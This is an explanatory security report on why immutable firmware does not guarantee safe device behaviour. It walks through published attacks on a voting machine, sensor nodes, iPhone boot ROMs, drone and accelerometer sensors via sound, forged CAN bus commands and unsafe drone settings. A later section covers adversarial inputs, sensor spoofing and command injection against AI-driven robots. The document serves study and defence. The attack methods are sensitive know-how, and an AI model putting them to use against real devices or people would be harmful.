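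The chips are EPROMs, which engineers can erase with ultraviolet light and reprogram. They sit in sockets, so someone who opened the case could also swap them, and another team had described attacks that involved replacing the chips or the processor. Checkoway and colleagues did not alter or replace the chips and supplied only data, so the firmware was immutable for the purposes of their attack.

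### How a memory cartridge took control

Election officials use a memory cartridge to load ballots into the AVC Advantage and take vote totals out of it. A second slot accepts auxiliary cartridges. Much of the software handles cartridge data safely, but Checkoway and colleagues found a buffer overflow in a program that officials do not normally use during an election. When this program reads a certain type of auxiliary cartridge, a crafted field in one of the files overwrites about a dozen bytes of memory that the program needs for something else.

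The overflow needed only a dozen bytes because it changed the program's record of where its stack was, which let the attacker substitute a false stack full of chosen addresses. The stack is the part of working memory where the processor keeps return addresses, the locations at which it resumes after each subroutine call. Return addresses change constantly while the program runs, so they have to be in writable memory even if every instruction is in ROM.

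An older kind of attack would then have sent the processor to new instructions in working memory, and the machine would have halted. Checkoway and colleagues instead used return-oriented programming, which chains together fragments of code already in the device. Each fragment does one small thing, such as copying a number, and ends with a return instruction. The return makes the processor take the next address from the stack and continue from there, so an attacker who fills the stack with the addresses of fragments can make the processor run them one after another. The attacker writes only the addresses, and all the instructions come from the ROM. Hovav Shacham, a member of the team, had introduced the technique in 2007, about two decades after engineers designed the AVC Advantage.

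Earlier researchers took their fragments from about a megabyte of code. Checkoway and colleagues used a single 16 kB section of the ROM, which held some data as well as code. The machine's Z80 processor made this easier because it treats every possible byte as an instruction or part of one. If it starts reading one byte into an instruction, it executes a different instruction that no programmer wrote. One fragment in the ROM normally loads the number 2 into a register, but if the processor starts a byte late, the same fragment writes a value to memory.

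The team combined such pieces by hand into a language of 39 instructions that can express any computation. They used it to run a sorting program on the real machine, where the fixed code interpreted the attacker's data as instructions.

The vote-stealing demonstration assumes an attacker who finds the machine unattended the night before an election. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Take Over Electronic Voting Machine with New Programming Technique* (2009) reports that the attacker needs a few minutes. The attacker must pick some low-security locks but can leave any tamper-evident seals intact. On election day, the 3.2 kB exploit lets the machine's own program collect the votes as usual. After the polls close, it moves half of one candidate's votes to the other and alters the individual vote records to match.

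The machine checks its totals against those records, and the check passes because both are false in the same way. Liu and colleagues' false meter readings passed the power grid's check for a similar reason. Without a paper record, officials have nothing outside the machine to compare the totals with.

The team had no source code or internal documentation. The computer scientist Andrew Appel had bought five of the machines for $82 at a government surplus auction, and the researchers worked out the design from one of them. They spent less than 16 person-months on the project and estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000, which someone seriously trying to steal an election could likely afford. They developed the exploit almost entirely in a simulator, and it worked on the first try on the real machine.

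### What the read-only memory achieved

The ROM did limit the attack. Stephen Checkoway told UC San Diego that "if you shut off the machine and reboot from ROM, the exploit is gone". To last until election day, the exploit therefore had to keep the machine from shutting down.

This was possible because the power switch only sets a flag for the software to read. When the attacker turned the switch off, the exploit darkened the lights and displays, except for the backlight of the operator's display, which the team could not turn off. The machine kept running on its internal battery, and would still be running when poll workers turned the switch on in the morning. The team confirmed on the real hardware that the exploit survived this false shutdown, and believed that the battery, designed to last 16 hours, would last the night. A switch that physically cut the power would have defeated the exploit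 in this form.

Restarting the machine restores its program but not the votes, which are data the machine must be able to write. Checkoway and colleagues point out that even if officials detect the attack, they cannot recover what the voters originally chose.

The AVC Advantage meets several of the LessWrong commenter's conditions for a system that cannot be hacked. It has purpose-built hardware, it runs code only from read-only memory, and it has no means of executing code from outside. But it does not meet the condition that input be exceptionally limited, because a cartridge holds a file system that the software must parse. It also does not meet the later condition that attackers have no physical access, since officials often leave voting machines unattended.

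The experiment covered one version of one machine, and the attack would have failed without a specific memory flaw in the cartridge software. UC San Diego notes that the machines then in use in New Jersey and Louisiana shared the same architecture but may not have had that flaw.

### A sensor node that could rewrite its own program

A processor can keep code and data in separate memories and still rewrite its code. *Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices* (Francillon and Castelluccia, 2008) demonstrated this on the Micaz, a common wireless sensor node. Its processor runs instructions only from program memory, and ordinary instructions can write only to data memory, which led many people to believe that code injection was impossible.

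But owners sometimes need to change the program on nodes they have already deployed, so each node has a bootloader, a small program that can copy a new image into program memory. To do this, it uses a special instruction that works only from the bootloader's own section. Francillon and Castelluccia used a buffer overflow and fragments of existing code, as in the voting-machine attack, but only to reach the bootloader's copying routine. The routine then wrote the attacker's program into program memory, where it survived a reset and could run like any other program.

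The node accepts radio packets of at most 28 bytes, far too small for a useful program. This limit slowed the attack but did not stop it. Part of the data memory kept its contents through a reset, so the attacker could deliver the program a little at a time. Francillon and Castelluccia also turned the attack into a worm of about 1 kB that a node could pass to its neighbours by radio.

They had added the overflow to a sample application and assumed that the attacker knew the contents of program memory and that all the nodes ran the same code. The experiment therefore shows what such a flaw would allow, but not how often sensor nodes have one. An automated search found the fragments needed to deliver the data in nine of ten applications. The exception was a nearly empty program of 0.6 kB.

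Francillon and Castelluccia describe an earlier attack by Gu and Noorani on the Mica2, which differs from the Micaz only in its radio. That attack used only the instructions already on the node. Its malicious packet could alter some of the node's data and spread to neighbouring nodes, but the attack ended once the node had processed the packet, and a reset removed its effects. The later attack was permanent because it wrote to program memory.

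According to Francillon and Castelluccia, a true Harvard architecture, in which nothing the processor runs can write to program memory, completely prevents remote changes to the code. They add that manufacturers rarely use such processors, because changing the program then requires physical access to each device. The Micaz has the usual, modified version. A buyer who wants immutable firmware therefore needs to know whether any instruction can write to program memory, which "Harvard architecture" on a data sheet does not establish.

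### Control-flow integrity and attacks that respect it

Return-oriented programming makes the processor jump to addresses that the original program would never jump to at that point. Control-flow integrity is a family of defences against this. Before the program runs, a tool works out its control-flow graph, which records which instructions may follow which. Before each jump to an address read from memory, an added check compares the destination with the graph and stops the program if the jump is not allowed. A precise version of this check would have stopped the voting-machine exploit at its first false return.

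Data-only attacks (also called non-control-data attacks) get around this check because they never change the order of execution. A well-known example targets WU-FTPD, a file server. The server briefly takes on full administrator privileges for one task, then returns to those of the logged-in user, whose ID number it keeps in memory. An attacker uses a memory flaw to change that number to 0, the administrator's ID. The server then carries out every step in the correct order but keeps its full privileges, because the user it returns to is now the administrator.

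In 2016 Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* that attacks like this can sometimes perform any computation. Previously, they had seemed limited to changing or leaking a few important values. Suppose a server has a loop that reads a message and adds the message's size to a running total. The program finds the two numbers through pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. If a flaw lets each message overwrite the pointers, each pass through the loop adds two numbers of the attacker's choice. Other lines in the loop may copy a value or follow a pointer, and the attacker can use these in the same way. The loop then works like a simple processor, with the attacker's messages as its program, while the server follows a path that its control-flow graph allows.

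Hu and colleagues searched nine widely used programs for such fragments and for loops that could chain them. They then checked what an attacker could reach from one publicly known flaw in each program.

| What Hu and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Usable fragments in the nine programs | 7,518 |
| Fragments reachable from the chosen flaws | 1,273 |
| Loops that could chain fragments | 5,052 |
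| Loops containing at least one fragment | 1,443 |
| Programs with fragments for every basic operation | 8 of 9 |
| Programs where the chosen flaw reached every basic operation | 4 of 9 |
| Programs with a confirmed ability to run any computation | 2 of 9 |

The two confirmed programs were ProFTPD, another file server, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Eight of the nine programs contain the necessary parts, but those parts may not fit together. Checking this meant searching an enormous number of combinations, and the researchers searched only a sample by hand, guided by intuition, so more programs might be vulnerable. In bitcoind, the Bitcoin server program, the chosen flaw did not reach any of the fragments they had counted.

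Hu and colleagues also built three complete attacks on ProFTPD. One stole the server's private encryption key, although the operating system had placed it at a random address. The attack started from a pointer at a known location and followed a chain of pointers to the key, calculating all the addresses inside the server. Another used more than 700 exchanges with the server to turn it into a bot that obeyed the attacker's commands.

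The remaining attack matters most for immutable firmware because it rewrote supposedly read-only code. On Linux, "read-only" is a permission that software can lift, and the library loader sometimes lifts it for legitimate reasons. The attack misused this ability to modify the server's code. It would fail against code in mask ROM, which software cannot make writable. But ROM would not prevent the theft of the key, because that attack left the code unchanged.

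All nine programs ran on Linux PCs, and the smallest had about 26,000 lines of code. A simple controller has far fewer fragments and may have no suitable loop, so the results on universal computation don't carry over directly to firmware. But an attacker may not need universal computation. Overwriting one number was enough to take over WU-FTPD, and changing one stored threshold flooded the tank in the earlier example.

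### Why defences against data-only attacks remain rare

Nine years after Hu and colleagues' paper, Chong (2025) reviewed the field in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* and found the threat still largely unaddressed. Data-only attacks get past the three defences that manufacturers have widely deployed: non-executable data memory, randomised addresses and control-flow integrity. Attackers have also gained better tools. In 2018 Ispoglou and colleagues automated the chaining that Hu and colleagues had done by hand, although Chong still considers the available tools prototypes with limited functions.

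The most thorough defence is complete memory safety, in which the program checks that every memory access stays within the intended object and that the object still exists. This would prevent all the memory corruption in this section, but one well-known implementation increases running time by an average of 116%. Another approach, data-flow integrity, records which instruction last wrote each value and checks that this instruction was a legitimate source when the value is read. Chong gives its average overhead as 43% to 104%.

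Methods that slow programs less also protect less. One that slows them by about 7% sorts all the objects in a program into at most 256 groups and checks that each instruction writes only to its own group. It does not check reads, so an attacker can still steal data. Another slows programs by less than 2%, but it requires modified hardware and can distinguish only two classes of data. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from papers that tested different programs. Chong concludes that such schemes are hard to deploy because they are too slow, are incompatible with existing software or hardware, or stop only one or two kinds of attack.

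A slowdown that only annoys a PC user can be unacceptable in a controller. A 116% overhead raises a 4-millisecond calculation to about 8.6 milliseconds, which still fits within a 10-millisecond cycle but not a 5-millisecond one. Most software defences also cannot be added to a device whose code is already in ROM, because they work by inserting checks when the manufacturer compiles the program.

### Flaws in the boot code of phones

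Someone found a flaw in the immutable code of iPhones that people already owned. This code, the boot ROM, is part of the processor chip and is the first code the phone runs. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) describes it as the root of trust for the phone's secure boot. Apple can update most of the software that runs after it.

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips. These chips are in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X, as well as some iPads, Apple Watches, iPods and Apple TVs. The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion reported in a security warning for the CERT Coordination Center that someone who has an affected device in hand and connects it to a computer while it starts can run any code on it.

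Hatleback and colleagues found that restarting the device limits the damage by overriding any changes the attacker made to its software during the session. An attacker without the owner's PIN or fingerprint also could not read information protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that guards encryption keys.

Apple's next two generations of phone chips, the A12 and A13, have a different flaw. On 18 June 2026 the security research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit that works on both and on the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) lists the affected phones as the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11 series. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* that usbliter8, like checkm8, requires physical access. It does not directly compromise the Secure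 Enclave either, but MacRumors relays Paradigm Shift's warning that control of the boot ROM opens up more ways to attack it.

Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to a combination of two faults. The hardware that handles USB connections can write incoming data outside the space reserved for it, and the A12 and A13 boot code leaves off a memory protection feature that would have blocked those writes. The older A11 is safe because its boot code corrects the storage position after every packet, and the A14 and later chips are safe because they switch the protection on. Apple cannot make either of these small changes to the boot code in chips it has already sold.

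The A13 had some protection against forged return addresses. It attaches a cryptographic code to some of them so the processor can detect changes. Paradigm Shift bypassed this hardware control-flow protection, but needed a much longer workaround than on the A12.

The usbliter8 exploit cannot write itself into the ROM, but reports differ on whether it survives a restart. MacRumors reports that part of it does. VPNCentral's *New usbliter8 BootROM exploit affects older Apple A12 and A13 devices* notes that the published code is labelled "tethered" in its own description, which usually means that the attacker must connect the device and repeat the exploit each time the device starts after being fully powered off. Both reports can be true if the exploit survives a restart that keeps memory powered.

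Updating the rest of the phone's software cannot remove either flaw, because the attacker takes control before that software loads. With usbliter8, the attacker can then make the phone start unsigned software without any checks. Paradigm Shift reported its findings to Apple before publishing them, which normally gives a manufacturer time to prepare a fix, but the firm's main advice to affected owners was to move to newer hardware. Hatleback and colleagues had likewise concluded that only replacing the device guarantees safety from checkm8.

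Unrepairable flaws can stay useful for a long time. In *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), Elcomsoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, describes boot ROM exploits as an important part of this work. The company was still using such exploits almost seven years after the release of checkm8, and it was discussing usbliter8 within a month of its publication.

### Blocking persistence at the cost of repair

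The owner of a machine with immutable code can always restore the original program, but any flaw in that program remains available to attackers. Which of these matters more depends largely on how easily an attacker can return.

Suppose a device has ten years of service left when someone discovers a flaw in it, and it restarts every day with cleared memory. If the code is immutable, each break-in lasts at most a day, but break-ins remain possible for ten years. If the code is rewritable, the manufacturer might release a repair after 90 days, but an attacker who got in before then may have installed code that stays hidden for a year. An attacker who needs to hold the device, as with the iPhone exploits, would have to break into the immutable device in person 365 times to control it for a year. The daily restart would give little protection against an attacker who can send the crafted input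 over a network, because they could break in again after every restart for ten years.

Connected devices make this worse. Gu and Noorani's packet disappeared from a node at reset, but the node could pass it to its neighbours first. In a network of identical nodes with immutable code, such an infection could keep circulating even though no node could store it permanently. The owner might have to restart all the nodes at once to clear it, and the next malicious packet could start it again. None of these experiments tested whether this happens, but it follows from how the packet spread.

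The benefit also depends on whether a restart actually stops the running software and erases working memory. The voting machine's power switch relied on software to shut the machine down, and the sensor node's memory kept the attacker's data through a reset. Francillon and Castelluccia suggest clearing the node's data memory at every start, but warn that some applications deliberately keep data there and that other versions of their attack might not need a reset. A switch that cuts the power and a start-up routine that erases working memory are both simple to build. They help an immutable device more than a rewritable one, because an attacker cannot have changed the immutable device's stored program.

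For equipment that moves things in the physical world, persistence may hardly matter. The tank in the earlier example went from a normal level to overflowing in 80 seconds, and an attacker who can control a valve for that long doesn't need to survive a restart. In some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, a restart may also be dangerous. Blocking persistence is more useful against spies and people trying to steal an election, who need to stay unnoticed until the right moment.

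A long service life strengthens the case for repair. Checkoway and colleagues note that voting machines can stay in service for twenty or thirty years, and consider it unrealistic to hope that any design will remain secure for that long. The designers of the AVC Advantage blocked the code injection attacks of their time, but testing in the 1980s would not have included a technique that Shacham published in 2007.

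Keeping the immutable part small, as Apple does, reduces the amount of code that has to be perfect, but that code still has to read some input. To use checkm8, an attacker must put the phone into Device Firmware Update mode, which lets an owner reinstall the phone's software over a cable. usbliter8 also attacks the boot ROM's handling of USB data. Apple needed code in the ROM that could accept repairs for the rest of the software, and researchers found flaws in that code that Apple cannot repair. A boot ROM without this recovery mode would expose less code to attackers, but a failed update could then leave the phone permanently unusable.

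Socketed chips like those in the AVC Advantage are another compromise. Officials can fix a flaw by visiting each machine to replace its chips, and no one can change the code remotely. The visits are expensive, and anyone who can get to the sockets unobserved can install harmful chips. Socketed chips may suit a few thousand voting machines in county warehouses, but not sensor nodes that nobody can collect.

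Edward Felten, another member of the voting-machine team, told UC San Diego that stopping attacks nobody has discovered yet requires either an extraordinary level of security engineering or a safeguard such as paper ballots that voters can check. A paper record lets officials discover a miscount and count again, whether or not the machine's code can be changed, but it does not prevent the miscount.

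## Experiments with false sensor signals and forged commands

The exploits against the voting machine and the phones needed a flaw in the device's code or hardware. In the experiments below, researchers made machines fall, spin or turn by supplying false readings, commands or settings, while the controllers ran their code as written. Most of these devices had rewritable firmware, but only one attack, on a car, depended on rewriting it. The others would also have worked on identical devices with their programs in ROM.

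### How sound becomes a false reading

Drones, phones and self-balancing scooters measure their own movement with MEMS (micro-electro-mechanical systems) sensors, which have tiny moving parts built into a chip. In an accelerometer, the moving part is a mass on springs. Acceleration displaces the mass, and the chip calculates the acceleration as $a = -kd/m$, where $k$ is the spring stiffness, $d$ is the displacement and $m$ is the mass. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, keeps its mass vibrating in one direction and measures how far rotation deflects it sideways.

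Both sensors infer movement from the position of the mass, so anything else that moves the mass produces a false reading. Sound is a pressure wave and pushes on the mass slightly. The effect is normally negligible, but at the mass's resonant frequency the small pushes build up into a large vibration. In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, modelled the accelerometer's measurement as the true acceleration $s(t)$ plus a contribution from the sound:

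$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_1 A_0 \cos(2\pi F t + \varphi)$$

Here $A_0$ is the loudness of the sound, $F$ is its frequency and $\varphi$ is its phase. The factor $A_1$ describes how strongly the sound affects the mass, and is largest at resonance. To test the model, the team shook an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a tone at the accelerometer's resonant frequency. The output was the sum of the two movements, as the model predicted.

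The chip then turns the displacement into a voltage, amplifies and filters it, and converts it into a number. The software receives only this number, which has the same format whether a real movement or a loudspeaker produced it.

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), by Son, Shin and colleagues, describes two experiments that falsified sensor signals without using sound. Shoukry and colleagues falsified a car's wheel-speed reading by placing a magnetic device near the sensor for the anti-lock brakes. Kune and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to put false signals on the sensing wires of implanted heart devices, and could make the devices withhold pacing or deliver a shock.

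### A drone that crashed in all 20 trials

To find out whether sound could bring down a drone, Son and colleagues first tested 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers, playing tones from a consumer speaker 10 cm away in a soundproofed chamber. Seven models resonated. At resonance, the readings of a motionless gyroscope varied up to 31 times as much as in silence. The other eight may also be vulnerable, because the test may have skipped over narrow resonances, and the manufacturers' data sheets listed resonant frequencies for five of them that the team could not reproduce.

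The team then built two drones, each using a different one of the seven vulnerable gyroscopes, and attached a small Bluetooth speaker 10 cm above each gyroscope. Drone A lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, while Drone B flew on unaffected.

Drone A's flight software explains the crashes. It uses PID control, a very common method that adds up three terms. The proportional term $P$ depends on the present reading, the integral term $I$ on the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term $D$ on how fast the reading is changing. In simplified form, the command to each rotor is

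$$\text{rotor} = \text{throttle} + P + I - D.$$

The sound made the gyroscope's readings jump up and down, so $P$ and $D$ became large enough to outweigh the pilot's throttle. In the trial the team recorded in detail, the drone dropped as soon as the sound began, although the pilot was commanding a slow climb. It climbed normally again after the sound stopped, because the attack had left nothing behind in the software.

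The software limited every rotor command to between 1,150 and 1,850, and this limit worked as intended throughout the attack. But the commands swung back and forth between the two values, and a drone cannot balance on rotors that do this. In a simulation, 37% of the recorded disturbance was enough to produce the full swing. Limiting each output separately therefore did not keep the drone in the air, and putting the limit in ROM would not have helped.

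Drone B was saved because the sound disturbed its gyroscope only around the vertical axis, which affects the direction the drone faces, and a magnetometer, which works as a compass, also measures that direction. Drone B ran different software, but its control method was essentially the same, and neither program saved it. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later retraced the path of such a disturbance from the sensor to the motors to study recovery.

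### Disturbing a sensor and controlling its output

Son and colleagues could make a drone fall but could not steer it. To steer a machine, an attacker has to choose the false reading, not just make it fluctuate. Trippel and colleagues showed that attackers can do this with many accelerometers because of weaknesses in the electronics between the sensor's moving mass and the software.

One weakness is in the filter, which should remove vibrations too fast for the chip to measure properly. The chip samples the voltage at regular intervals. If a fast vibration gets through the filter and completes a whole number of cycles between samples, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle. The software then registers a steady acceleration that does not exist. The attacker can change this false value by varying the sound.

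The other weakness is in the amplifier. Suppose the vibration makes the signal alternate between +10 and −10, which averages to zero. If the amplifier cannot go below −4, its output alternates between +10 and −4, with an average of +3. The filter smooths out the alternation and leaves the average, so the software again receives a steady false acceleration reading, which is larger when the sound is louder.

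The team tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, using two chips of each. Fifteen models had the filter weakness, 13 had the amplifier weakness, and 11 had both. To show that they could control the output, the researchers made motionless sensors produce a signal that spelled "WALNUT" when plotted.

The amplifier weakness lets an attacker control a sensor indefinitely. The filter weakness gave only one or two seconds of control over digital sensors, because their sampling intervals were slightly irregular. It gave tens of seconds of control over analogue sensors connected to a more accurate converter.

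Tu, Lin and colleagues argued in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) that earlier attempts had neglected these timing irregularities, so few had shown effective control over sensors inside real products. The timing errors matter because the sound vibrates much faster than the chip samples. A 20 kHz tone completes half a cycle in 25 millionths of a second. If the sampling times drift by that much, a false push to the left becomes a false push to the right. An attacker must keep correcting for the drift to steer a drone, though not to crash it.

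Susceptibility also varied greatly between products. Three of the 20 models, all automotive sensors from the same manufacturer, showed no effect. False readings from that manufacturer's other two automotive models never exceeded 0.15 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), while a model typically used in defence and aerospace gave false readings of up to 7.9 g. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the affected ones. A buyer could avoid much of this risk by choosing a different sensor, without changing the code.

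The demonstrations on complete products were harmless. A $5 speaker made a Fitbit count 3,000 steps an hour while nobody was walking. A music file played on a smartphone controlled the phone's accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car.

### Steering a machine by listening to it

An attacker outside a machine usually cannot see its sensor readings and so cannot tell how far they have drifted. Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, solved this problem by building a second control loop around the victim's. They assumed that the attacker could not read or alter the victim's firmware, hardware or internal data. This assumption restricts the attacker at least as much as immutable firmware would.

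They describe the victim's output as

$$Y(t) = G\big(X(t) + p(t)\big),$$

where $X$ is the true input, $p$ is the false part added by the attacker, and $G$ is the victim's control system. The attacker cannot change $G$ or measure $p$ exactly, but can observe $Y$ from outside. In these experiments a microphone picked up the noise of the victim's motor, and a program estimated changes in the motor's speed from it about eleven times a second. The program then adjusted the sound coming from a loudspeaker until the motor did what the attacker wanted.

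The first target was a commercial self-balancing scooter, with the speakers 3 to 5 cm away. A plain resonant tone made the wheel rock back and forth but gave the team no control over it. Once the program began adjusting the tone, the wheel turned in the chosen direction and reached a high speed. The second target was a test rig the team had built from a motor and a gyroscope, 0.6 m from the attacking equipment. The program sped the motor up, held its speed, slowed it down and sped it up again, in a planned sequence.

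Tu and colleagues describe their control as relative and coarse. They could make the motor go faster or slower, but could not set an exact speed. They gave no success rates, so the paper shows that such an attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

Fixed code may make this kind of attack slightly easier. An attacker can learn how a scooter responds by practising on another of the same model, and that knowledge stays accurate if $G$ never changes. None of the experiments measured this effect.

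### Messages without proof of origin

An attacker who can send commands does not need to feed a sensor false signals. Sending commands is easy on many older networks because a controller cannot check who sent a message.

Most cars connect their controllers through a CAN bus (Controller Area Network), a design from the 1980s in which every controller on the wire receives every message. A classic CAN message contains an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier indicates what the message is about and how urgent it is, and the checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise. The message has no sender address or signature, so anyone who can put messages on the wire can send one that appears to come from another controller, such as the parking assistant. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, has the same weakness. In its original form, a device that receives a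 valid request to change a stored value makes the change without requiring a password.

The designers of these networks expected only trusted equipment to be connected. They also had to work with slow processors and strict deadlines, and eight-byte messages left little room for proof of origin. Manufacturers later connected the same networks to phones and the internet, but had to keep the old message formats so that existing parts would still work.

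In 2013, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, plugged a laptop into the diagnostic ports of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius and sent forged messages that interfered with the brakes and steering. In 2015, they reached a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its cellular connection. They made it lose drive on a highway and could disable its brakes at low speed. Some commands worked only at low speed because the receiving controllers were programmed to refuse them at higher speeds.

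Miller and Valasek's remote attack on the Jeep did involve changing firmware. The processor they had reached in the entertainment system could not send CAN messages, but a neighbouring chip could, so they replaced that chip's firmware with their own version. Immutable firmware in that chip would have blocked this step, although a memory flaw in its original code might have given them another way to send the messages. The forged messages then went to controllers that the researchers had not reprogrammed. An attacker who can plug into the diagnostic port, as the researchers did in 2013, doesn't need the neighbouring chip.

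Drones and robots have similar problems. Son and colleagues mention that the AR.Drone, a popular consumer drone, had an unencrypted wireless link and remote-access services that required no authentication. Another researcher used similar weaknesses to make one drone hijack another. *From bits to atoms*, a survey by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how the same could happen in robots that use middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's programs. If the middleware does not authenticate its participants, an intruder's program can join the network and send a false target speed, which may drive the motors beyond their safe range. The survey offers this as an illustration and does not measure how often it would succeed.

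Feng and colleagues also point out that a device on the wire between a controller and a motor can alter commands in transit. The motor can then do something other than what the controller commanded, even when the controller's code, inputs and outputs are all correct.

### Settings that are safe only separately

A command can also change a controller's settings. Each new value may be reasonable in itself and still be dangerous in combination with another.

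Suppose a drone corrects its tilt at regular intervals of $T$ seconds, with a strength set by a gain $g$. If its tilt error is $e$ before a correction, a simple model gives the error afterwards as

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - gT)\,e.$$

The software accepts any gain from 1 to 15 and any interval from 0.02 to 0.2 seconds. Each correction removes 30% of the error with the highest gain and the shortest interval ($gT = 0.3$), and 20% with the lowest gain and the longest interval ($gT = 0.2$). But with the highest gain and the longest interval, $gT = 3$ and each correction multiplies the error by −2. A tilt of 1 degree becomes 2 degrees the other way, then 4, 8 and 16 degrees, within 0.8 seconds. Both settings pass their range checks, so the software would have to check the product $gT$ to catch the problem.

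In 2019 Taegyu Kim and colleagues published RVFuzzer, a tool that searches the control software of drones and other robotic vehicles for places where it fails to reject dangerous settings. The tool changes settings, singly and in combination, and checks whether a simulated vehicle becomes unstable. In two widely used open-source programs, ArduPilot and PX4, it found 89 such flaws, 87 of them previously unknown. An attacker could exploit one with a single ordinary-looking command from the ground station, without injecting code or deceiving a sensor. The physical effects were simulated, so the count is better evidence of missing checks than of how many real drones would crash.

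Compiling a safe set of gains into ROM would remove the attack, but as with the pressure limit, nobody could then adjust them, for example for a heavier load. Range checks in ROM would be just as permanent, so badly chosen ones could not be corrected.

### Robots that interpret what they see

Many newer robots use trained models to interpret camera images and choose actions. Attackers can exploit these models even when the sensor works correctly, by making them misinterpret what it records. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats three kinds of attack separately. Sensor spoofing falsifies the data the robot collects, command injection makes it carry out malicious orders, and adversarial attacks alter its input slightly so that the model misclassifies it.

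Feng and colleagues review physical attacks, including stickers that made image models misread road signs. They also describe attacks that fire laser pulses at a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with reflected light, so that it registers obstacles that aren't there. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle may be working exactly as its designers intended. In a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, false data can affect the robot's reasoning about its task as well as its perception of its surroundings.

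Making the model's parameters immutable would not stop such attacks, and a sticker that works on one robot would probably work on every robot with the same parameters. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that manipulations of the physical environment can remain effective across different models and even after software updates. Updating a device therefore helps less against these attacks than against a memory flaw, which a manufacturer can usually remove completely.

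Ma and colleagues also argue that small errors grow as they pass from perception to decision to action. One reason is that a robot's components rarely share estimates of their uncertainty, so the robot may move quickly when it should slow down and look again. They add that individually safe actions can cause harm in sequence, much like the drone settings above. If they are right, approving a robot's actions one by one and storing the approved list in ROM would not make the robot safe.

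These arguments come from a survey. Much of the experimental evidence behind such surveys concerns single components, and some of the most serious outcomes occurred only in simulation. Feng and colleagues cite one example in which a false GPS position interfered with a self-driving system's detection of traffic lights, and the simulated car ran a red light.

### From the laboratory to the field

The sound experiments have the most complete measurements, and they took place at very short range.

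| Experiment | Distance | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, gyroscopes | 10 cm | 15 models | 7 resonated |
| Son and colleagues, drones | 10 cm | 2 drones | One crashed in 20 of 20 trials, the other was unaffected |
| Trippel and colleagues, accelerometers | 10 cm | 20 models | 17 affected, 13 of them open to indefinite control |
| Tu and colleagues, scooter | 3–5 cm | 1 scooter | Wheel steered, no success rate given |
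| Tu and colleagues, test rig | 0.6 m | 1 rig | Motor speed steered, no success rate given |

In open air, sound pressure is inversely proportional to the distance from the source, so moving a speaker from 10 cm to 10 m away cuts the pressure by a factor of 100. Son and colleagues calculated that a source producing 140 decibels at 1 m, about the output of some commercial long-range loudspeakers, could bring down their drone from 37.58 m away. They did not test this. They noted that it is hard to aim at a drone in flight, which is partly why they had attached the speaker to the drone.

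The attack was very reliable against drone A, which crashed in all twenty trials. But Son and colleagues had given both drones gyroscopes they already knew to be vulnerable, so the results can't be used to estimate what fraction of drones on the market would crash. The sensors also date from 2017 or earlier, and manufacturers may have changed their designs since then.

Attackers must also know which sensor a product contains and how it responds to sound, which they can learn fairly easily by buying the same product and taking it apart. Trippel and colleagues found that the two chips they tested of each model behaved the same way. Some of their attacks were harder to reproduce from outside, because keeping the false signal aligned with the chip's sampling required feedback from the sensor under attack. Tu and colleagues' microphone can replace that feedback, but only if the attacker can observe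 the machine's movements.

These limits make it hard to estimate how often such attacks would succeed in the field. They matter less for whether immutable firmware would prevent the attacks, because distance and equipment determine whether a false signal reaches the controller. Once it does, the firmware processes it as usual. A single drone that falls while running its original code disproves the claim that unchanged code guarantees safe behaviour.

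An attacker can send forged commands from anywhere the target's network reaches, whereas a loudspeaker has to be near its target. Miller and Valasek's Jeep was on a cellular network that covered much of the United States.

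## Accidents and attacks in working control systems

Accidents and attacks show how false input has affected equipment that people relied on, outside laboratory experiments. It helps to sort these incidents by asking whether the same harm would have followed if the device's code had been made unchangeable the day before. The answer is often mixed, because many attackers changed firmware, settings and commands in the same operation.

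### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the movement to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the A330's flight computers push the nose down when the angle approaches the limit.

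Three separate units sent air data to the computers. Two worked normally throughout the flight, but unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor sometimes combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The unit did not mark the false air data as invalid. Most of the spikes were within the allowable range, so a range check would have passed them.

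The flight computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either differed greatly from the other two units, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt well with single spikes, but not with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart:

1. A spike from unit 1 made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3°.
2. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers went back to averaging. Unit 1 was sending another spike, of 50.6°, so the average was $(50.6 + 2.3)/2$, or about 26°.
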